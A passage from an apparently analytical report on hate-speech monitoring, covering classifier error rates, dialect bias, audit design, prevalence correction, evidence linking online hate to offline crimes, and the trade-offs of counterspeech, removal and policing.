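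Precision fell by half for the support vector machine and by two thirds for AlBERTo, even though both had more and newer training data each month. Capozzi and colleagues attribute the decline to news events that bring new vocabulary. In the first quarter of 2019, for example, the word most typical of hateful tweets was "globalcompact", a reference to a UN agreement on migration.

However, new vocabulary should mainly make a classifier miss hate speech, and AlBERTo's recall did not fall. Another possible cause is that hate speech became rarer, but the published scores are too inconsistent to show whether it did. For the same February test tweets, AlBERTo's scores imply that 9% were hateful, and the support vector machine's imply 18%. An operator who repeats the test should report the share of hateful posts each month along with precision and recall.

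People also leave platforms. UNOSAPG describes a shift from text on Facebook and Twitter to images and video on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and to private groups on messaging apps. Suppose a monitor finds 50 hateful posts among 1,000 a day, and then users who wrote 400 of the harmless posts move elsewhere. The hateful share rises from 5% to 8.3%, although nobody has posted more hate. If the hateful users leave instead, the share falls, but they may be posting just as much hate on another platform.

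Losing a data feed can shut down a monitor. HateLab and Contro l'Odio both relied on Twitter's API, and at X's current prices even the 17,000 relevant tweets a day would cost Contro l'Odio about $31,000 a year. A partial loss is harder to notice. If a feed stops for a weekend and the software records zeros, the baseline falls, and normal data can trigger a false alert when it returns. The operator should record those hours as missing and set an alert for unexpected drops in the number of posts collected.

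Adding a source can also distort a trend. The Costa Rican programme reported a 255% increase in hateful messages over three years, but it began with Facebook and Twitter and later added Instagram and Reddit. UNOSAPG does not mention any adjustment for this, so some of the increase may come from searching more platforms.

Retraining a classifier can distort a trend line even when the new version is better. If 1,000 of every 100,000 posts are hateful, an old classifier with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 600 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones. A new classifier with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate flags 800 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones. On the day of the change, the number of flagged posts drops from 1,590 to 1,295, so the chart shows a 19% fall in hate speech even though the actual amount hasn't changed.

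When a classifier is updated, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same posts for a month, mark the date of the change on the chart, and rescore older posts with the new version. Rescoring requires stored posts, but UNOSAPG advises programmes to treat all social media data as personal and to keep it only as long as they need it. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample from each month, protected as private data, and rescore only that.

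## Measuring how often the monitor is wrong

An operator who reports a rise in hate speech, or calls an account hateful, needs to know what share of the flags behind the claim are correct. Published scores are a poor guide because researchers usually test classifiers on datasets where hate speech is far more common than on a real platform. A classifier that is right about three flags in four in such a test can be wrong about most of its flags in actual use.

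### Tests on one day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues measured the gap by running the same classifiers on earlier labelled datasets and on HateDay, their random sample of 240,000 tweets. They tested publicly available hate speech models, the commercial toxicity detector Perspective API and two small language models. They report average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision over all thresholds. A classifier that ranks every hateful tweet above every other tweet scores 100%, and one that scores tweets at random gets about the share of tweets that are hateful, here 0.7%.

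| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck, short cases that researchers wrote to test known difficulties | 87.2% |
| Earlier labelled datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% would happen to any classifier, because precision drops when hate speech is rarer. But the results on HateDay are also poor in absolute terms. The dataset has 12 samples, one for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. The best classifier did not exceed 50% in both precision and recall at the same threshold on any of them.

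*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by much of the same team, extends the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day and adds a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model found much of the hate speech, but with very low precision. This may be partly because it was prompted to look for subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. Newer models may do better, and anyone who can still obtain the tweets can test this, because the annotations are public.

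The two studies' prevalence figures, 0.7% and 0.29%, differ mainly because the studies define hate speech differently. HateDay includes attacks on political groups, while the later labels follow Twitter's policy at the time, which did not protect those groups. In HateDay, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful and 66% of that hate was political. Excluding it leaves about 0.34%, compared with 0.25% in the later study. The remaining gap is small and could be due to chance or stricter checking, since the lead author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. The choice of samples matters little, because under the later definition prevalence was 0.29% for the eight languages and 0.27% for the four countries.

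The definition of hate speech also changes a classifier's measured precision. A flagged attack on a political party is correct under HateDay's definition but a false positive under Twitter's policy.

### Which posts classifiers get wrong

Raising the threshold does not get rid of posts that are offensive but not hateful. In HateDay, such posts made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful posts even among the highest-scored tweets.

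Another common error is flagging quoted hate as hateful. One high-scoring tweet only asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Counterspeakers are at risk of this error because they often have to repeat what they condemn. The COVID-HATE classifier seems to have handled counterspeech fairly well, though. Its precision and recall for all three labels together imply that it called at most about 20 of the 517 counterspeech tweets (4%) hateful, and that at least 80 of its roughly 100 wrong flags were on neutral tweets. It probably helped that the classifier had a separate counterspeech label and that tweets on which the annotators disagreed had been removed.

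Classifiers also miss some kinds of hate more than others. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the hateful tweets that the best classifier ranked outside the top 1%. Political hate was over-represented among them in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in seven. A monitor using such a classifier would understate how much of the hate is sexist.

Performance varies greatly by language and country. The best classifiers had an average precision of 23% for the five European languages in HateDay and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Among the country samples, it ranged from 9% for Kenya to 43% for India. The amount of labelled data did not explain the differences. Tonneau and colleagues found that performance correlated strongly (0.76) with how well the targets covered by earlier datasets matched the targets of hate in the sample. The correlation comes from only 12 samples, though, and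 India's score is also higher because it had the highest prevalence of hate speech, 1.7%.

Disagreement between annotators does not explain the weak results for Turkish either. In the later study, the Turkish annotators agreed with one another more than those of any other language, yet the best available classifier, Perspective API, had an average precision of only 2%. Perspective API does not officially support Turkish.

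Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a word list to two recent multilingual moderation models. The test cases shared words but differed in meaning, such as the same slur used as an insult and as a term of solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless cases less well than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

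They also found that a system can appear fairest in a language it classifies poorly. A classifier that never flags anything in Arabic has a false positive rate of zero there, but it misses all the hate speech. An operator therefore has to report both recall and the false positive rate for each language.

### Dialect bias

Classifiers also make more mistakes with some dialects of a language they otherwise handle well. Sabadin and colleagues summarise the evidence on African American English. In 2019, Sap and others found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Part of the cause was the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In the same year, Davidson and others trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one.

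Reclaimed slurs cause similar errors. Four classifiers correctly labeled only 18% to 40% of HateCheck's harmless examples of such slurs, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Another study that Sabadin and colleagues cite found that many prominent American drag queens scored higher than white nationalists on a widely used measure of toxicity.

Language models have not solved the problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave models tweets with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and measured which racial stereotypes the models associated with each. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, although it had made Sap's human annotators fairer, and the bias remained after safety training. The two studies measured different things, but adding the dialect to a prompt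 may not help.

A modest difference in error rates can distort a monitor's results. Suppose 10% of posts are in a dialect with a false positive rate of 0.8%, and the rate for all other posts is 0.4%. In both groups, recall is 76% and 0.3% of posts are hateful.

| Per 100,000 posts | In the dialect | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Correct flags | 23 | 205 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 359 |
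| Share of posts flagged | 1.03% | 0.63% |
| Precision | 22% | 36% |

The dashboard would rate the dialect's speakers as 64% more hateful than everyone else, although the two groups post hate equally often.

Buyers cannot assume that developers have checked for bias. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 36% of the studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though those published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to test for it. Only 30% fully addressed implicit hate, such as coded language and sarcasm.

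### How much hate human reviewers can find

Classifiers are better at ranking posts by how likely they are to be hate speech than at deciding which ones are, so reviewers can start with the highest-scored posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewers who read the top 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most samples. If they read the top 10%, they would find 70% to 90%, but only 40% in Turkish. In English, the top 10% amounted to 5.1 million tweets a day.

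In the later study, reviewers who read the top 3.2% of tweets would find about half of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, roughly one in every 22 tweets they read would be hateful. If a monitor collected 100,000 posts a day, reviewers would have to read 3,200 of them to find about 145 hateful ones. At 100 posts an hour, this would take four people eight hours each.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* also simulates this kind of review for the whole of Twitter. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is

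*N* = *M* × *r* × *h* / *k*

Here *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the number of tweets each reads in an hour, *h* the hours each works in a day and *k* the number of people who read each tweet. The researchers set *r* to 100, *h* to 8 and *k* to 3, so 300 moderators could review 80,000 tweets a day. The simulated moderators start with the tweets that have the highest value of

hate score × log(1 + *e*)

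where *e* is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The main result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to tweets the moderators reviewed, which the researchers treat as exposure that moderation could prevent.

The researchers assume that 31% of the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 worked on hate speech. With that many moderators, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the exposure across the six languages for which figures exist. The next table gives the staff and cost for all eight languages.

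| Goal | Readers per tweet | Moderator positions | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing exposure is cheaper because the top 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement, while two thirds received none in the first ten minutes. For English alone, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. The researchers conclude that hate stays online because of platforms' spending choices rather than technical limits.

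The simulation probably overstates how much exposure moderation would prevent. It ranks tweets by the same ten minutes of engagement that it then counts as prevented, whereas real moderators would have to predict later engagement from early figures. It also assumes that reviewers recognise hate correctly, although the study's annotators agreed only moderately (a three-annotator kappa of 0.50).

The ranking also works better for a platform than for a monitor that looks for new communities. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so every tweet without early engagement ends up at the bottom, however hateful it is. Two thirds of the hateful tweets would rank there, probably including many from the small, isolated clusters in which Uyheng and Carley found more hate. An operator who wants to find such clusters should rank by the hate score alone, or reserve some of the reviewers' time for posts without early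 engagement.

### How many flags in COVID-HATE were correct

In COVID-HATE's labelled sample, He and colleagues' classifier found 76% of the 429 hateful tweets, or 326. Its precision was 76.5%, so it flagged about 426 tweets, about 100 of which were not hateful. The sample had 1,861 non-hateful tweets, so the false positive rate was about 100/1,861, or 5.4%.

If 0.3% of the full collection were hateful, the classifier would correctly flag 228 of every 100,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 5,400, a precision of 4%. It would then have flagged 5.6% of the collection, but it actually flagged only 0.65% (1.34 million of 206 million tweets).

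The false positive rate in the full collection must therefore have been much lower than in the test. This is probably because He and colleagues picked extra tweets with hateful and counterspeech terms for labelling, and these are harder to classify than the news and advertisements that make up much of the rest. If recall was still 76%, the precision depends on the prevalence, which is unknown.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 tweets | Wrong flags per 100,000 tweets | Precision | False positive rate |
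|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76 | 572 | 12% | 0.57% |
| 0.3% | 228 | 420 | 35% | 0.42% |
| 0.65% | 494 | 154 | 76% | 0.15% |

All three rows are compatible with the published figures, so the number of correctly flagged tweets could be about 160,000 or about a million. We can't use HateDay to tell which is right, because COVID-HATE covers hate against only one group, which lowers the prevalence, but collects tweets partly by searching for slurs, which raises it. Recall may also have been below 76%, since He and colleagues removed the tweets their annotators disagreed on. With a recall of 50% and a prevalence of 0.3%, precision would be 23%.

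If two people had each labelled the same 400 tweets, chosen at random from the 1.34 million flagged ones, they would have known the precision to within about five percentage points. At 30 seconds per tweet, each would have needed less than three and a half hours.

### Errors in accounts and clusters

Errors grow when the unit changes from posts to accounts, because under He and colleagues' rule a single flagged tweet could make a user hateful. The 23.9 million users in the collection posted 8.6 tweets each on average. If everyone posted exactly that many and nobody posted any hate, a false positive rate of 0.34% would still mark

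1 − (1 − 0.0034)^8.6 = 2.9%

of the accounts. This is the share of users that He and colleagues report as hateful.

If every account had posted the same number of tweets, the three false positive rates in the table, 0.57%, 0.42% and 0.15%, would by themselves have caused 4.8%, 3.6% and 1.3% of accounts to be flagged. The classifier flagged at least one tweet from 3.3% of accounts, including people who had also posted counterspeech. The two higher figures exceed that total, so accounts cannot have posted equally if prevalence was 0.3% or less. He and colleagues report that a handful of users wrote most of the hateful tweets. If the wrong flags were concentrated in the same way, they would have affected fewer people. Still, nobody can tell from the published data how many of the 697,098 "hateful users" had ever posted hate.

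Requiring a second flag helps with most accounts. At a false positive rate of 0.34%, an account with 8.6 harmless tweets would have about a 0.04% chance of getting at least two wrong flags, but one with 500 would have a 51% chance. An operator can require more flags from accounts with more posts. Requiring seven from an account with 500 harmless tweets would reduce its chance of wrongly reaching the threshold to about 0.2%.

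This works only if errors are independent. Someone who regularly quotes slurs to condemn them, or writes in a dialect the classifier misreads, will be wrongly flagged much more often, so a person still has to read the posts.

Clusters contain many posts, so random errors matter less. If the false positive rate is 0.5% everywhere, a harmless cluster with 100 posts may show 0%, 1% or 2% hate on a given day. With 10,000 posts, it will nearly always show between 0.36% and 0.64%. Large clusters therefore all have roughly the same error added, so the operator can compare them.

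Systematic errors do not average out. In the next example, members of a harmless cluster write in a dialect that the classifier often misreads.

| | Cluster with some hate | Harmless cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hateful posts | 100 | 0 |
| Recall | 60% | – |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Flagged posts | 110 | 200 |

The harmless cluster looks almost twice as hateful. Chance would change these counts by only about 10 to 15 posts, so the ranking would be the same nearly every day, and collecting more posts would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Such clusters are likely in practice because, as Ahmed and colleagues found, users of African American English tend to be linked with one another. Comparing a cluster with its own past is safer than comparing it with others, as long as the classifier and the way its members write stay the same.

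### Correcting the measured prevalence

An operator who knows the error rates can remove their effect from the total. The formula is

true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

To correct a monitor's count for its errors, subtract the false positive rate from the share of posts it flags, then divide by the recall minus the false positive rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this correction for its own classifier. If a monitor flags 0.65% of posts, with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the true prevalence is (0.65 − 0.5)/(76 − 0.5), or 0.20%.

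When hate speech is rare, the corrected estimate of prevalence is sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the estimate falls from 0.20% to 0.07%. At 0.7% the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a real prevalence. To measure a false positive rate near 0.5% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, annotators would have to label about 20,000 random harmless posts, and the estimate of prevalence would still be rough. *AuAu* accounts for such uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples both the labelled test data and the results, and recalculates the error rates and the corrected estimate each time. The spread of these estimates shows how uncertain they are.

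Error rates can also change between the month in which the operator measured them and the month being corrected. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, separate two assumptions that an operator might make:

- Recall and the false positive rate stay the same. This fits cases where people first hold an opinion and then express it in words.
- The share of posts that are hateful at each score stays the same. This fits cases where the label depends on how readers judge the text.

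The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose an audit finds that 0.3% of posts are hateful and that the monitor flags 0.65% of posts, with a recall of 76%. The next month, the monitor flags 1.3% of posts.

| Assumption | Estimated prevalence in the next month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same recall and false positive rate | 1.16% | 3.9 times |
| Same share of hateful posts among flagged and unflagged posts | 0.53% | 1.8 times |

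Hate speech fits neither assumption perfectly. During a crisis, more people may want to post hate, and more harmless posts may also mention the group under attack. Wu and Resnick point out that a better classifier reduces the difference between the two estimates. They applied their framework to 2022 comments on news topics, using Perspective API as the classifier and labels made by crowd workers in August 2021. They found that about 13% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit. When a monitor shows a sudden rise, the safest response is to label a new sample of that week's posts, which removes the need for either assumption.

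### Violent posts

Threats and calls for violence matter most for preventing violence, and classifiers identify them worst. Evkoski and colleagues tested their Slovenian classifier on 10,000 random tweets from the months after their training data. They also had some tweets labelled by two people and others labelled twice by the same person. The table gives the F1 score for each label. The scores for people measure how closely two sets of labels agree.

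| Label | Same person twice | Two people | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Inappropriate | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Offensive | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Violent | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

For the first three labels, the classifier agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another. For violent tweets it does much worse than that, so the difficulty of the task cannot be the main reason for the gap. Evkoski and colleagues attribute it to the small number of examples, since only about 0.1% of Slovenian tweets were violent. At that rate, the 10,000 test tweets contained perhaps 10 to 15 violent ones, so the score of 0.26 is uncertain.

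An F1 of 0.26 doesn't show whether a monitor's main fault is false alerts, missed threats or both. If precision and recall are both 0.26, about three in four alerts are wrong and the monitor misses about three in four threats. If precision is 0.15 and recall is 1, the monitor finds every threat but most alerts are wrong. If precision is 1 and recall is 0.15, every alert is correct but the monitor misses most threats. Anyone who plans to act on the alerts needs both figures.

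Searching for explicit phrases does not solve the problem. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, researchers searched all 375 million tweets from one day for nine phrases that openly call for killing members of a protected group. They read all 90 matches and found only five real calls for violence, a precision of under 6%. Their labelled sample suggests there were about 11,000 violent hateful tweets that day in the eight languages studied.

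### Auditing a monitor

An audit measures these errors on the monitor's own posts. People have to label the posts, because platforms' removal decisions can't serve as labels. Five months after the hateful tweets of September 2022 appeared, Twitter or the users who posted them had removed only about 20%, hardly a larger share than for comparable harmless tweets. The operator's main decision is which posts to have people label.

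A purely random sample wastes most of the labeling effort, because 10,000 random posts would contain only about 30 hateful ones at a prevalence of 0.3%. Wu and Resnick suggest using the classifier's scores to choose the sample, labeling more posts from score ranges that contain few posts, and then weighting the results by the size of each range. Suppose a monitor collects a million posts in a month and flags 6,500.

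| Posts | Number | Labelled | Hateful among the labelled | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 | 400 | 140 | 2,275 |
| Next highest scores | 50,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 600 |
| All others | 943,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 2,800 |

Precision is 140/400, or 35%. Recall is harder to measure. If annotators label 1,000 random posts from the last group and find none hateful, up to 0.3% of the group, or about 2,800 posts, could still be hateful (at 95% confidence). Recall could then be between 40% and 79%, even without counting the uncertainty in the other two samples. If they label 10,000 posts and find none hateful, recall would be at least 72%. An operator who cannot label that many posts should report the precision and say that the recall is uncertain.

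A complete audit could follow these steps:

1. Write down the definition of hate speech, including whether political groups count, and keep the classifier and threshold unchanged during the audit.
2. Draw the sample by score as above, from posts that are newer than the training data.
3. Have two native speakers label each post without seeing its score, and a third person decide where they disagree. Include people who know the relevant dialects. As Evkoski and colleagues did, give some posts to the same person twice, because a classifier can hardly be expected to agree with annotators more than they agree with themselves.
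4. Calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate with their margins of error, then repeat this for each language, dialect and target group, and for counterspeech. Label violent posts separately, and add extra posts with high scores for violence because a general sample will contain almost none.
5. Compare the gap between the best and worst groups with what chance would produce. Sabadin and colleagues warn that a simple gap is too large even when a system serves everyone equally. If 11 languages all have a true false positive rate of 5%, and annotators label 400 harmless posts in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 3.5 points on average.
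6. Draw a random sample of the accounts that the monitor calls hateful, and read enough of each one's posts to judge whether the label is right. Do the same for the clusters it ranks highest, using random posts from each cluster instead of the most popular ones.
7. Keep a record of every alert and of what a reviewer concluded about it, because chance alone will trigger some alerts when a monitor makes thousands of checks a day.
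8. Repeat the audit every few months, after each retraining and during any surge in flagged posts, and give the results to everyone who receives the alerts.

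## Choosing a preventive intervention

Even a correct alert shows only that people are posting more hate. Whoever receives it has to judge whether attacks or harassment are likely to follow, which depends on how online hate relates to offline hate. The two can be correlated, meaning they tend to rise together. Online hate can also rise first, which makes it useful for prediction, or it can cause some of the offline hate. Suppose news of a murder leads people to post slurs on Monday and attack strangers on Wednesday. A charity could use the two days' warning to prepare, even though the news caused both the slurs and the attacks. But deleting the slurs would prevent attacks only if the slurs had influenced some of the attackers.

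### Hateful tweets and recorded crimes

In *Hate in the Machine*, Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between hateful tweets and racially or religiously aggravated offences in London. They counted tweets and offences in each of 4,720 small census areas for eight months between August 2013 and August 2014. Police had recorded 6,572 offences, and a classifier labelled 294,361 of the 21.7 million tweets with a known location (1.4%) as hateful. The table, calculated from the study's coefficients, shows how much higher the number of offences was for every 100 additional hateful tweets in an area in a month.

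| Offence | Comparing areas and months | The same, allowing for total tweets | Comparing each area only with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 25% | 14% | 12% |
| Criminal damage | 42% | 14% | 3% (could be chance) |
| Harassment | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| All offences | 19% | 10% | 10% |

The article's text gives 0.4% for harassment, but that figure is for a single tweet. Controlling for total tweets lowers the estimates because busy places have more tweets and more crime. The last column is the most relevant to a monitor, which tracks changes in one place over time. When Williams and colleagues added total tweets and ethnic mix to that comparison, the link held mainly in areas with many Black and minority ethnic residents.

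Williams and colleagues argue that such models can show whether online hate comes first, but they compared tweets and crimes from the same month. A hateful tweet about an attack ten days earlier would strengthen the link as much as one posted before the attack. The title of Cardiff University's press release, *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities*, implies that online hate speech causes these crimes, but a summary of the study on OUPblog rules out that conclusion.

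A follow-up in Los Angeles, partly by the same team, had mixed results. *Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime* (Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues, 2019) compared 1.8 million geotagged tweets with hate crimes from 2017 and 2018. Each additional tweet against Muslims or Jews in a census tract was associated with 4% more religious hate crime, but each additional anti-Black tweet was associated with 31% less racist crime. The researchers suspect that the classifier mistook African American users' harmless uses of the n-word for hate. If so, their map of racist tweets partly showed where Black people tweeted. In a second analysis, which divided the City of Los Angeles into 300-metre squares, places within 600 metres of a tweet classified as racist had about twice the risk of racist hate crime.

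*Hate in Word and Deed* (Wiedlitzka, Prati and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hate appeared first online or offline. It used weekly counts, over 53 weeks in 2016 and 2017, of anti-Islamic tweets from the UK (159,309 in total) and of Islamophobic incidents and offences recorded by London's police (about 1,240 of each). The study applied Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve the forecast of another beyond what its own past values provide. Past incidents (p = 0.009) and offences (p = 0.014) helped to predict tweets, but past tweets did not help to predict incidents (p = 0.34) or offences (p = 0.35). The paper suggests that news of offline hate encourages people to post more hate online.

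The test could easily have missed a short warning, because weekly totals hide a lead of two or three days. Three of the four standard criteria for model selection also favoured a model with no data from past weeks, which cannot show whether tweets or attacks predict each other. The result is therefore weak evidence that tweets never come first, but it does show that a monitor may be detecting the reaction to an attack that has already happened.

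Major events can also raise both online hate and hate crimes. In *Hate speech and hate crimes*, Bozhidarova, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared California tweets about Black and LGBTQ+ people with FBI hate crime records. Both peaked around the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 and Pride Month in June. Tweets about Black people dropped off within a month, while anti-Black crimes stayed fairly high for up to six months, and the two were uncorrelated over the whole period (0.02). Many of the tweets were supportive, so the study is only weak evidence about hate speech itself. Still, an operator who ended a response when the tweets dropped off would have stopped much too early.

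### The "Chinese Virus" tweets

The clearest sequence from words to incidents comes from March 2020. *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (Cao, Lindo and Zhong, 2022) used the dates of incidents reported to Stop AAPI Hate. Donald Trump first tweeted the phrase "Chinese Virus" on 16 March and used it in four tweets on 18 March. Hateful tweets and Google searches for the phrase peaked on 19 March. Incidents peaked on 20 March, at 125% more than the day before. A monitor of hateful tweets would have given about one day's warning.

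The jump was larger by 59 incidents per 100,000 Asian residents in counties that voted for Trump in 2016 than in those that voted for Hillary Clinton. Cao and colleagues also express this difference as more than 4,000%, which is so high partly because reported incidents had been rare. Rates are also unstable where few Asian people live, since one incident in a county with 1,000 Asian residents gives a rate of 100 per 100,000.

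Most of the incidents were verbal harassment or shunning, and the researchers found little evidence of an effect on physical assaults. The reporting centre opened on 19 March, so people may have been more likely to report incidents from that week. Cao and colleagues point out that reports peaked on 23 March, three days after incidents did, which makes this explanation less likely.

Lu and Sheng (2021), in *How Racial Animus Forms and Spreads*, found that each additional Trump tweet mentioning both China and COVID-19 was associated with 8% more anti-Asian incidents on the same day. They also found that, from 2014 to 2018, areas had more anti-Asian hate crimes in months when more people searched Google for an older anti-Asian slur. The previous month's searches added little explanatory power. Local tweets containing the slur did not correlate with hate crimes, perhaps because people search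 in private for things they would not post in public. An operator could therefore add search data to a monitoring platform, though searches gave no clear advance warning of hate crimes.

The best causal evidence comes from *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023). To compare counties whose Twitter use differed for reasons unrelated to prejudice, the study used data on where people who joined Twitter at a 2007 festival came from. Hate crimes against Muslims rose considerably more after the 2016 primaries in counties where more people used Twitter. They also tended to increase in the few days after Trump tweeted about Muslims. These results concern Twitter use and one politician's posts, so they do not show that the slurs a monitor counts cause crimes. They do support alerts for posts by prominent people, which may come before a general rise in slurs.

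Rises in online hate are therefore better evidence that a group needs help now than of where an attack will happen next.

### Support and public messages

Supporting a targeted group is useful even if no attack follows, because online abuse is harmful too. Cao and colleagues note that a text-message crisis line had been receiving a steady 2,200 or so texts a week from people identifying as Asian, and that the number rose by 50% in the week of Trump's first "Chinese Virus" tweet. A charity that received an alert could add staff, tell community groups what is happening and explain how to report incidents.

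The evidence that such support works is weaker than a trial would provide. According to Cardiff University, a Welsh Government official cited an evaluation of the Wales Hate Crime Report and Support Centre, which found that the centre had contributed to a 20% increase in reporting while victimisation fell by 28%. The centre operates all year, so the evaluation does not show the effect of support offered in response to an alert. That effect would also be hard to measure, because good support can raise the number of recorded crimes. A police chief who looked only at that number might conclude that the support had failed.

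A false warning would waste some staff time. It could also frighten people into staying at home, so a charity should offer help without predicting attacks.

Public messages reach more people. In Jahani and colleagues' Nigerian trial, participants reposted an account's hateful posts about 3% less for each additional percentage point of its audience assigned to receive videos against ethnic hate. Those videos ran as a planned campaign, and a message written overnight in response to an alert may work less well. Police accounts may be good messengers, because Cardiff's researchers found that information from the police was among the longest-lasting on Twitter in the 36 hours after terror attacks.

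Timing can make a message look more effective than it was. Incidents had already fallen from their peak to their earlier level when Trump tweeted on 23 March 2020 that it was important to protect Asian Americans, so the tweet did not cause that fall. If a warning is false, a public message can also spread a slur or rumour that few people had seen, so officials should condemn the abuse without repeating it.

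### Counterspeech

Researchers have tested counterspeech in randomised trials on real accounts. In a trial described by the University of Zurich, researchers used machine learning to find 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic content. They randomly assigned each user to a control group or to receive a message that appealed to empathy with the targeted group, used humour or warned of consequences.

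Only the empathy messages had a consistent effect. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, people who received them posted about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments than the control group and deleted more of their old ones. The reduction in new hateful posts over four weeks was only 0.1 standard deviations. If both figures describe the same outcome, the standard deviation was about three times the average, which suggests that a few people wrote many of the posts. The result may then depend on how those few people reacted.

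*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later field experiment in which this related approach also reduced hate speech and its amplification. These results concern posts, so they do not show that counterspeech prevents attacks.

Counterspeech is mild, but it can insult a recipient who did nothing wrong. At the 35% precision in the audit example, an operator who replied to 1,000 flagged accounts would reproach 650 people over posts that were not hateful. Some of them would be counterspeakers who had quoted a slur to condemn it. At 30 seconds per post, one person could check all 1,000 posts in a little over eight hours.

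### Human review and removal

This check is the main benefit of human review, since reading a post prevents nothing until someone acts on it. The review simulation described earlier estimated that moderators at Twitter's 2023 staffing level could prevent about a quarter of exposure to hateful tweets, which is probably too optimistic. If a warning is false, the person whose post was flagged may never notice that a stranger has read it. Review is harder on the reviewers, because reading hate speech day after day can harm them.

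The best evidence on removal comes from Reddit's bans of whole groups. These bans reduced hate speech in affected users' other Reddit comments by 20%, although some of it may have moved to Voat. The 2026 spreading model predicts that mass bans can backfire, but only under assumptions that nobody has tested against real bans.

Removal also often comes too late. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Williams and colleagues report that the first complaint came after the twelfth minute. Facebook took the video down within an hour, but users re-uploaded it more than two million times across four platforms.

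Removing posts can also weaken a monitor. Twitter banned hateful conduct in December 2015 and later added filters that hid abusive posts. Cahill and colleagues collected less hate speech in Los Angeles than they had expected, and they believe many of the most hateful users had left for Gab, Voat and similar sites. They give this as one reason their results were less conclusive than those from London. If an operator gets hateful accounts removed, the monitor's counts will probably fall, and that fall may have little to do with offline risk.

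A wrongful removal does more harm than a mistaken reply. The user loses an audience and perhaps a source of support, and may be one of the people the rule is meant to protect. Banning an online group also affects members who never posted hate. Platforms can restore an account after an appeal, but a group whose members have scattered may not re-form.

### Extra policing

To target patrols, police need to know where an attack is likely, and the London figures help little with that. The average area had 0.17 recorded offences a month, or about one every six months. If 100 more hateful tweets raise that rate by 10%, the chance of at least one offence in the month rises from about 16% to about 17%. Police who patrolled 100 such areas would find about one more area with an offence than if they had patrolled 100 average areas.

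Williams and colleagues argue that social media data could avoid some of the bias of predictive policing, because police do not produce the data and the method treats minorities as likely victims instead of offenders. The Los Angeles results give reason to doubt this. Tweets classified as racist were associated with fewer racist crimes in one analysis and more in the other, so they would have been an unreliable guide for patrols. If the classifier had misread Black residents' own tweets, the patrols could also have led to more stops of the people they were supposed to protect. Williams and colleagues warn that predictions do not necessarily lead to good policing and that classifiers need frequent testing.

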